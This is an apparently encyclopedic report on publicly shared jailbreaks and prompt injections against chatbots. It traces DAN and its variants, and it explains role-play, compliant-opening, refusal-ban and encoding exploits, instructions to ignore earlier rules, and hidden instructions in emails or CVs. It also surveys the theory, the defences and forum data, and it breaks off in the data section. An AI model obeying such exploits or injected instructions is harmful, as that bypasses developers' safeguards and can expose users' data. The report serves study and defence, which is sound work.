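# Publicly shared jailbreaks and prompt injections against deployed chatbots

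## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the chatbots they target

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot's model to give an answer that its safety training or its developer's filters should have blocked. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a chatbot got from someone else, either the company that runs it or the person it is working for. Both are ordinary text, so anyone who can type can use them. People post them on Reddit, Discord, X, Telegram and prompt-collection sites, where strangers copy them, rate them and fix them when they stop working.

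OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks a college student posted a prompt called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, on a Reddit forum. Other users rewrote it and numbered their versions like software releases. Developers respond to such prompts with patches, which are changes to the chatbot meant to stop a known exploit. Whether a patch can work depends a good deal on which part of the chatbot the prompt got past and which company controls that part.

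### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, described the process in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) as a very complex lookup that finds the most probable next word. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that builds a chatbot on it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a shop that wants an assistant on its website will usually rent a model from a developer and build only the rest of the chatbot.

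A model that has only been pretrained will continue a request for a phishing email about as readily as a request for a poem. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Because this training changes the model itself, the refusals carry over to every product built on it. In *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of blog posts that goes back to 2022, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of Llama 2, an older Meta model that resisted harmful requests even without an operator's instructions.

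Those instructions are the system prompt, text that the company running the chatbot places before the user's messages and that the user usually doesn't see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a typical example, which tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should answer concisely. A system prompt can also contain restrictions. It is very easy to change because the company only has to edit a paragraph, whereas changing safety training means training the model again.

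Many chatbots also run filters, which are separate classifiers that check the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

Chatbots can also use tools to search the web, open a file, read email or place an order. Software reads the model's output, carries out the requested action and returns the result to the model as more text. A system that repeats this loop until it finishes a task is called an agent.

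All of this text reaches the model as one sequence. Software joins the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, any page a tool has fetched and the user's new message end to end. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given everything so far:

P(next token | system prompt + conversation + fetched text + new message)

Everything to the right of the bar is a single input, with no separate channel for rules. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt precedence, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and the learned tendency to follow the system prompt first sometimes fails.

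In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate some text from English to French. The text was itself an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a long warning to his prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model should translate it anyway, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the trick the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in database software. The flaw arises when a programmer builds a database command by pasting a username into it. An attacker can then enter a username containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and the database runs whatever follows as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

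Willison at first hoped for the same arrangement in language models. Goodside proposed something similar, which was to put the user's text in quotation marks as data, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, got past it with text that closed the quotation early. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post saying that true separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of these models. He still called the problem unsolved in November 2025.

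### Three kinds of attack

If the sequence doesn't firmly separate one author's text from another's, a reader can't tell from the form of the text what kind of attack it is. It is more useful to ask whose rule the text breaks, who wrote it, and who is worse off.

| Attack | Whose rule breaks | Who writes the text | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The developer's, held in safety training or filters | The user, or a stranger whose prompt the user copied | Mostly people outside the conversation, and the developer's reputation |
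| Direct prompt injection | The operator's, held in the system prompt | The user, or a stranger whose prompt the user copied | Mostly the operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | The user's own request, and often the operator's instructions too | An outsider who controls a web page, post or file that the assistant reads | Mostly the user |

The last row differs from the others because the user is the victim. Willison's standard example is an email assistant called Marvin. Its owner makes an ordinary request for a summary of the five latest messages, but one of them contains instructions for Marvin to forward all the owner's mail to a certain address and then delete it. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same distinction by what an attacker needs. A jailbreak or direct injection requires only the ability to send the model messages, while an indirect injection requires control over something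 the model will read.

Public sharing complicates the middle column because the person who enters a prompt from a forum usually didn't write it. The writer may never learn how anyone used it.

### The dispute over the terms

Writers on the subject don't agree on these words, and much of the disagreement is about whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection.

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking in a March 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. A web note, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, records the post's two definitions. Prompt injection attacks applications that combine untrusted text from a user with a trusted prompt from the application's developer. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the models. Willison holds that an attack is not prompt injection unless it involves combining trusted and untrusted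 text.

His reasons are mostly practical. He argued that the usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of a real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. He was writing in early 2024, about much weaker models than today's. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do, so it can be large for an assistant with access to private mail.

He also worried that companies would buy the wrong protection. A detector trained on known jailbreaks may catch a sentimental story that leads up to a request for a weapon recipe but miss a polite instruction to forward the latest sales figures, because nothing in the instruction looks forbidden outside the one application where it does damage. He found that people who dislike safety filters tend to dismiss injection as a dispute about censorship, although anyone who wants a trustworthy assistant needs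 protection from it.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose lists of software risks many security teams use, takes the opposite view. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection broadly, as any case where prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026. According to Akamai, an internet security company, prompt injection remains in the top two, with a wider definition of the attack surface.

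NIST has changed how it classifies jailbreaks. In a note on an earlier edition of its catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison complained that it misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition introduces a broader class, the "direct prompting attack", which covers any attack that the main user of a system makes through messages. Jailbreaks are direct prompting attacks that aim to get round restrictions on the model's output, while direct prompt injections exploit the joining of the user's text to higher-trust instructions. The glossary treats neither as a subset of the other.

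The body of the document does not always follow the glossary. Its passage on defences uses "direct prompt injection" where the glossary's term is "jailbreak", and it lists jailbreaking among the techniques for *indirect* injection, which the glossary's definition rules out.

Xinyue Shen and colleagues, who collected jailbreak prompts from forums, nearly reverse OWASP's usage by listing injection as one tactic inside a jailbreak prompt. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote about the company's Atlas browser in October 2025 and used "prompt injections" only for malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails and other sources. His usage excludes what users type into a chatbot themselves.

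Sander Schulhoff, writing for Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing, writes that an exchange on X changed his mind about this. Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, and a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Prompter doubted that it counted as prompt injection. Willison's explanation and a diagram by the researcher Kai Greshake settled the question for Schulhoff.

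OWASP seems right about the mechanism. Nearly every deployed chatbot has a system prompt, so nearly every jailbreak a user types is joined to trusted text. Taken literally, Willison's test would therefore make most of these jailbreaks injections too. He concedes that the two overlap a good deal. ChatGPT's early image feature held many of its restrictions in a system prompt, where an injection could reach them, and jailbreaking techniques can also break defences against injection. Shen and colleagues are right about the prompts people write, since a single forum post often tells the model to forget its instructions in order to get something it was trained to refuse. Willison is right about the consequences, since the two attacks have different victims and different people can act against them.

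From here on, this report uses the table's definitions. "Jailbreak" means defeating the developer's safety training or filters, and "direct prompt injection" means a user overriding the operator's instructions. "Indirect prompt injection" keeps its usual meaning. Some prompts are both jailbreaks and direct injections. In doubtful cases, it helps to imagine the chatbot without its system prompt. If the model would still have refused the request, the prompt that got an answer was a jailbreak, and if only the operator's instructions stood in the way, it was a direct injection.

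### One forum post and three chatbots

A forum post might contain a role-play prompt that tells the model to set aside its earlier instructions and speak as a character with no rules, with a blank at the end for a request.

A user copies the post into a general chatbot and fills the blank with a request for a convincing phishing email. If the model writes the email, the post has worked as a jailbreak. It has bypassed a rule the developer set, and the harm falls on whoever receives the email. Only the developer can do much about it, by training the model further or adding a filter. OWASP's entry likewise states that safeguards in the system prompt and input handling can reduce injections, but that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

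Another user pastes the post into a shop's assistant and asks for a 90 per cent discount, or for a chemistry essay. No developer trains a model to refuse chemistry essays. The rule that confined the assistant to questions about orders and returns was the shop's, so this is a direct prompt injection, and the shop pays for it. The shop can also act without waiting for anybody. It can tighten the system prompt or check the assistant's replies before they go out. Better still, it can leave discounts to ordinary software that the model has no power to overrule. The developer can help by training the model to give system prompts more weight. (If the user asks the shop's assistant for the phishing email, the post has to get past the shop's instructions and the developer's training, and the attack is a jailbreak and an injection at once.)

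Somebody else asks a browsing assistant to summarise the week's popular threads on the forum. The assistant fetches the post with the other threads, and the post's text becomes part of the model's input sequence. If the model follows the post, it writes the summary in the voice of the lawless character, which is only a nuisance. It would be much worse if the poster had added a line telling any assistant that read the page to send its user's private messages somewhere. Both are indirect prompt injections, and they harm a user who has never seen the post. A jailbreak posted for people to copy can become an injection merely because an assistant reads it, even if the poster never intended that.

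The user of the browsing assistant can do very little here. The forum can delete the post if a moderator notices it, and the developer can train the model to ignore instructions in fetched text. But most of the responsibility falls on the operator, who decides what the assistant can do after it reads hostile text. Vassilev and colleagues advise designing such systems to assume that injections will happen, for instance by letting the model access untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

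In October 2025, Meta published a rule of thumb that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or data, or it can change things and communicate with the outside. An assistant that reads a public forum already has the first, so unless a person supervises it, it must give up either access to the user's mailbox or the ability to make changes and communicate with the outside. Willison approved of the rule but warned that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta then changed the label on such pairings from "safe" to "lower risk".

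### Exploit and payload

In the forum post, the text before the blank is the exploit, the reusable part that gets the model to comply. The request that fills the blank is the payload. An exploit that works with many different payloads is a universal jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues use "transferability" for a separate property, whether an attack also works on models other than the one its author tested. An exploit can make one company's chatbot comply with almost any request and still have no effect on a competitor's.

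Some exploits are passages that the user pastes in front of a request. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these can include an order to begin the answer with words of agreement, a ban on refusing, a demand for an informal style in which refusals are less likely, or a role to play. Other exploits take a little more work because the user has to change the request itself, such as by putting it into a cipher, translating it into a less common language, or breaking up its sensitive words.

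The split also divides the labour between people who write exploits and people who use them. Finding an exploit takes patience and some feel for how models respond. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reports that the original "Do Anything Now" prompt took its author about an hour and a half of testing. Anyone could then copy it in a few seconds without knowing why it worked. One competent writer can therefore supply many people who could never have written the prompt, and they can use it with payloads the writer never thought of.

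Separating the exploit from its payload also makes the defender's job harder. An exploit with its blank unfilled may contain nothing that any rule forbids, so a filter for dangerous subjects has little to detect until somebody adds the payload. Blocking one payload leaves the exploit available for the next. Patching the exploit itself is more useful because it can stop many payloads at once, but the patch has to recognise the exploit after people have reworded it.

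### The first "Do Anything Now" prompts

Walker, a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only his first name, wrote the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreak. He posted it in December 2022 as u/walkerspider on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for users of the chatbot, under the title "DAN is my new friend". Users there were already showing one another how to make ChatGPT behave like a computer terminal or talk about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a teenage "mean girl", and others were building deliberately "evil" versions. Walker told Getahun that he meant his version to be neutral.

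The prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". It describes DAN as free of the usual limits on AI and not bound by the rules set for it. These instructions were the exploit, and the payload was whatever the user asked next. The Washington Post recorded questions as varied as who killed President Kennedy, when machines would outgrow human control, and what DAN thought of Hitler. When ChatGPT slipped back into its normal manner, users reminded it to stay in character.

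Within days, some users found that the DAN prompt no longer worked on certain questions, and they suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, and its chief technology officer had said in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had patched DAN deliberately or an ordinary update had happened to break it.

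Users responded by changing the wording until it worked again and posting the result as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. At some point, Walker said, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted in early 2023, kept the character and added a game. ChatGPT began with 35 tokens (points in the game, not the units of text a model processes) and lost some each time it dropped the role. According to the prompt, it would cease to exist if it ran out.

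The threat was empty because users can't switch ChatGPT off, but SessionGloomy and many others reported that it brought the character back. According to Ceze, the model produces a plausible continuation without thinking about the threat, and in human writing the plausible response to a death threat is to be frightened and comply.

Those prompts date from ChatGPT's first months, and their success against it is weak evidence about current models. Role-play as a technique has outlasted their specific wording. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed it as a method of attack, with DAN as an example, and judged that leading models remained vulnerable to many of the methods on their list.

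## Theory: why safety training leaves exploitable prompts

Walker found his "Do Anything Now" prompt by trial and error, which didn't show why it worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation that researchers still use. They attributed jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

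### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chatbot's model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These goals usually agree. A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives makes these goals conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or writing something very improbable.

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a user asks for the murderer's name, the model refuses. The user asks again, telling it to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence saying that the solution follows. That sentence is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. In the text the model learned from, people who announce a solution almost always go on to give it, so the most probable continuation is the murderer's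 name.

Mismatched generalisation means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. For example, a model may have learned Morse code in pretraining. If its safety training only included refusals of plain-language requests, it was never trained to refuse a harmful question written in Morse code.

"Do Anything Now" mostly exploits competing objectives. Wei and colleagues point out that its many rules for playing the character rely on the model's training to follow instructions. The prompt also requires replies to open with the character's name, which makes an ordinary refusal less likely to follow.

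"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested its explanation on 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. It paired some attacks with near-copies that lacked the element thought to make them work. Telling GPT-4 to begin with a compliant opening produced forbidden answers to 22 per cent of the requests, against 6 per cent when the opening was only a greeting. Rules that banned common refusal phrases produced them for 25 per cent, and the same rules reversed produced none. The models are long out of date, and the gap between 22 and 6 per cent is only about five requests. Still, these comparisons support the explanation better than a high success rate would, because they show which part of the prompt made the attack succeed.

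The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, so the encoding was of little use against it. GPT-4, the more capable model, was less safe here because it could read the requests, and it answered about a third of them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either weakness. A developer can add Morse code or Base64 to the safety training, but a more capable model will be able to decode other formats that nobody thought to include. They called for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a simple filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a forbidden request written in it.

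Competing objectives look harder to repair. The training recipe for InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so even safety training had to balance refusals against text that was likely under the pretrained model. This argument is weaker to the extent that developers have since changed the recipe.

Training against one known technique did little to stop the others. Claude v1.3 seems to have been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. The model even refused a harmless question asked inside the same role play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

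A weakness of this explanation is that its two categories are broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak once it has worked. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of commercial models and admitted that their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and described the specific reasons for many failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) drew a narrower prediction from it. If safety training covers only familiar patterns, combining techniques that a model resists individually should sometimes succeed, because the combination is further from anything in the training. The study presented its compound attacks as support for mismatched generalisation.

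### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

None of this rules out the possibility that enough safety training could close every gap. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions it can't, unless it removes the unwanted behaviour altogether. They describe the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

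P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt arrives. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the shares, and by Bayes' rule the new odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence in a prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore raises the odds of P₋. Suppose a model is polite except for a rude component with a share of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the rude component as under the polite one. Six sentences bring the odds to about even, and nine bring them to a thousand to one in favor of the rude component. If the developer trains the rude share down to one in a billion, the user needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

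The theorem makes this precise. Each sentence gets a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the ill-behaved component's average score is never above some negative number γ. A suitable prompt can then bring the model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β is a lower limit on how strongly each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊, measured as the average logarithm of the probability ratio. In the example, β is about 2.3, and with ε at 0.01 the formula gives just under nine sentences.

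Much depends on the assumptions. That α is above zero is easy to accept, since a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. It is a stronger assumption that P₋ stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and stronger still that the two components stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. If a long run of villainous sentences became as typical of the well-behaved component as of the other, further sentences would stop shifting the odds. (An appendix extends the result to cases where the difference shrinks slowly.)

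With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a system prompt only lengthens the attack, roughly in proportion to its own length. Refusals earlier in a conversation have a similar effect, because they are well-behaved text that the user has to outweigh. Generating n answers and returning the best one adds (log n)/β sentences to the attack, so in the example the attacker would need three more sentences if the best answer were chosen from a thousand.

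Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2. Since nobody can extract the components of a real model, they trained a copy to show an unwanted trait and used its output as the prompt. The original model took on the trait after a few sentences. The traits were things like disagreeableness, which is much less serious than giving usable instructions for a weapon. Based on hints in the experiments, they also conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and therefore easier to bring out with a prompt.

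The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find such a prompt. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which a forum user can't access. The experiment showed that a trained copy can stand in for P₋, but this requires a model the attacker can train. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't establish that a long answer would be accurate or useful.

It also does not cover a chatbot with a separate filter, because a filter can block every answer, while choosing the best of n answers always returns one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) does address filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it constructs language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones, and it identifies settings where checking the output is also computationally intractable. These models were constructed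 for the proof, so how well filters work on deployed models has to be tested experimentally.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't transfer

Both theories concern what a model will write, but prompt injection also raises the problem of whose instructions the model follows. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs with an initial, explained why the fix for SQL injection, sending commands and data separately, won't work here. Programmers can enforce that separation in a database because the engine processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model has no such difference inside it.

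In one example of prompt injection, a recruiter's AI assistant scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the assistant to approve the candidate. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can keep rewording the text. Marking the CV as data helps only if the model then doesn't follow instructions in it.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that language models can ever be fully fixed, so he advises designers to limit what a successful injection can do. For example, he recommends that a model reading someone's text drop to that person's level of privilege. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give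 a stranger.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models internally represent the tags that developers use to mark different speakers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different speakers' tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the speaker from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 per cent with the right tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The model had apparently learned to identify speakers largely by their style, which an attacker can imitate.

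A proof from June 2026 goes further. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that turn trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. If a detector has to tell from a representation which kind of text it came from, and both kinds are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

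½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

The preprint is by independent researchers, and one step in its proof deserves some caution. A word in a system prompt and the same word in a web page have the same representation when they enter an ordinary model. The proof assumes that these representations still overlap deeper in the model, where context has altered both. This is plausible, given what Ye and colleagues found, but the proof doesn't establish it. A defence could also fall short of perfect protection and still stop nearly every attack.

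### Designs that separate instructions from data

Pant and colleagues exempt systems whose design enforces the separation, for instance with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text or an external program that decides which actions to allow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives three requirements for real separation. Text must be labelled by the channel it arrived through, not by its content; something outside the model must be able to check the label before anything runs; and text labelled as data must be unable to trigger a command. Proposals so far meet these requirements to different degrees.

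Some defences change the model itself. A model normally turns each token into a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) leaves that list unchanged if the token is part of an instruction and applies a fixed rotation to it if the token is data, so the model can tell the two apart from its first layer. On one set of injection tests, this reduced the average attack success rate from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent without any training on attacks. The tests covered only single exchanges, and somebody had to know in advance which text was data. The paper does not cover general-purpose chatbots, where a user's message can mix instructions and data.

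In September, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) published a more elaborate version in *Origin Is All You Need*. The application labels each token as coming from the operator, the model, the user or an outside source. A learned adjustment then reduces the model's attention to outside text when it generates output. They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of indirect injections, with little loss of usefulness, and say the design held up against attackers who could see the model's internals. The protection depends on the application labelling every token correctly. Because the model learns to discount outside text, there is also no proof that such text can never act as an instruction.

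Other designs leave the model unchanged and put ordinary software around it. CaMeL (2025) builds on Willison's earlier two-model proposal, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it clearly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the file he mentioned in his last email. The plan is to find the email, extract the file name and send that file to Bob. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still change the file name, so the software also records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this before sending anything.

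According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, at comparable task performance. But it can't do some tasks, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to those where the untrusted text itself contains the steps. If the user says "do what Bob's email asks", the planning model can't write a plan without reading the email. The surrounding software can also have bugs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) notes that such systems easily go wrong where tracked information enters or leaves, and offers a version with computer-checked security theorems.

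These designs address indirect injection, where the web page or email clearly should have no authority. They do much less about jailbreaks. Someone who pastes a role-play prompt from Reddit into a chatbot is the user, whose instructions the chatbot is supposed to follow. Correctly labelling the prompt as the user's doesn't determine whether the model should refuse it. Zhang and colleagues say, however, that their mechanism can be extended to jailbreaks. Direct injection falls between the two, because the operator and the user can both give legitimate instructions and the model has to rank them.

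### The arithmetic of crowd search

If exploitable prompts exist, the next question is how soon somebody finds one. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a working exploit, and that attempts are independent. The chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a forum whose members make 3,000 attempts between them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a prompt that works.

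| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 3,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 26% | 95% |

If a patch makes exploits ten times rarer, a crowd can cancel the gain by making ten times as many attempts. The patch still makes a lone user ten times less likely to find an exploit.

Real attempts aren't independent, because forum users copy one another. A thousand small variations on an idea that the developer has already patched may be little more likely to succeed than one attempt. But copying can also help, because someone who starts from a prompt that nearly works has a better chance than someone who starts from nothing.

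The probability also varies between forbidden requests, so using the average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all requests have a p of 0.01 and the other half 0.0001. After 1,000 attempts at each, nearly all the easy requests and about a tenth of the hard ones succeed, which makes 55 per cent overall. Putting the average p into the formula would predict 99 per cent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many unequal problems can improve far more slowly, following a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve for repeated automated jailbreak attempts is a clean power law, so extrapolating from a few hundred attempts to many thousands is risky.

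False alarms accumulate by the same formula. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this point about automatic judges, but it also applies to forum users. If people wrongly count 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes, 90 failed attempts have about a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one false report of a jailbreak.

Once somebody posts a real exploit, other users no longer have to search for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, finding an exploit takes 1,000 attempts on average. A hundred people working separately would need about 100,000 attempts for each to find one. If the first to succeed posts the prompt, the group needs only about 1,000 attempts, and the other 99 people can copy the prompt, at least until the developer patches it. The post can also alert the developer, so sharing an exploit may shorten the time it works.

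All of this depends on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which theory doesn't supply. Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that some prompt will work where its assumptions hold, but it sets no lower limit on how often people's attempts find one. If p were one in a trillion, a billion attempts would have about one chance in a thousand of success, and the exploit would exist but wouldn't matter in practice. If p were one in a thousand, users of a moderately busy forum would probably find it. Both cases are compatible with the proof, and we can distinguish them only with records of real attempts.

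## What forums and chat logs record

People who post jailbreaks rarely post their failed attempts, so a forum can't show how often attempts succeed. It does record who posts prompts, how long they keep revising them and how far the prompts spread. Logs of real chatbot conversations show what people typed, including prompts that failed and prompts copied by people who never posted anything themselves.

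For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted on forums between December 2022 and December 2023 and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

### Finding the prompts

The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-collection websites (AIPRM, FlowGPT and JailbreakChat) and two existing data sets. Shen and colleagues chose the Discord servers by checking the 20 largest listed under "ChatGPT" in a public directory and keeping those with channels for sharing prompts.

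The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels to find the jailbreaks. On two of the Reddit forums, they took posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which has since closed, they treated every post as a candidate. Software extracted the prompts from the Reddit posts, and two researchers independently reviewed the results.

As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three labellers therefore told the two kinds apart consistently, but kappa doesn't measure how often they agreed with the users' tags. The check also couldn't find untagged jailbreaks on r/ChatGPT, because those never entered the collection.

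Jailbreaks made up 9 per cent of the prompts Shen and colleagues collected, but that figure mostly reflects how many prompts they took from each source, not how common jailbreaks are among shared prompts. They took only 176 prompts from r/ChatGPT, which had more than 163,000 posts, and all 176 were jailbreaks. AIPRM contributed 3,930 prompts, of which 25 were jailbreaks.

In this collection, the word "jailbreak" also covers prompts written for a single purpose. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, wanted only universal jailbreaks, so they relabelled the data, starting from 2,674 entries. About 35 per cent were universal. (They had removed duplicates by source and date, not by wording, so the 2,674 total isn't comparable with 1,405.) Many of the rest were long role-play stories written to get explicit content out of a model, with nowhere to insert a different request.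 Such a story can still be a jailbreak, but it is much less useful to someone with another purpose.

### Sorting prompts into families

Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 jailbreaks by wording. For each pair they calculated a similarity from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to put this on a scale from 0 to 1 is

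similarity = 1 − (distance / length of the longer text)

"Stay in character" and "Stay in the character" are four insertions apart, and the longer phrase has 21 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/21, or about 0.81.

The researchers linked every pair of prompts whose similarity was above 0.5, about 4,500 of nearly a million pairs. They then used the Louvain algorithm to find groups with many more internal links than chance would produce. This gave 131 prompt families, which the paper calls "jailbreak communities". Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140, so the count doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. The 0.5 threshold was a judgement call, and a different one could have changed the count more.

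A family is a set of prompts with shared wording, and the people who posted them may never have spoken to one another. Two prompts can belong to the same family without being very similar if a chain of intermediate versions connects them. But someone who translates a prompt or rewrites it from scratch will probably start a new family, even though the idea is the same.

About nine in ten families were small, with fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. Large families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread while others vanish. That is plausible, but luck and publicity probably matter too, because in their tests prompts from small families worked nearly as well as those from large ones.

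The earliest and most widespread family, "Basic", contains "Do Anything Now" and its close variants. In the next family to attract wide attention, "Advanced", users tell ChatGPT that it is running in a special developer mode and add several other tactics, including an order to ignore earlier instructions and a ban on admitting ignorance. "Advanced" prompts average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for "Basic".

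The first "Basic" prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius. Walker had posted the original on r/ChatGPT in December, but the collection's prompts from that forum begin only in February. The collection therefore missed the start of its best-known family. Its other dates are also those of the earliest copies Shen and colleagues found, and the prompts may have been posted earlier.

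### How coordinated the posters were

Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts of any kind, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (78.7 per cent) did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. If few of those jailbreaks were duplicates, these 28 accounts, 3.5 per cent of the jailbreak posters, supplied nearly a fifth of the collection.

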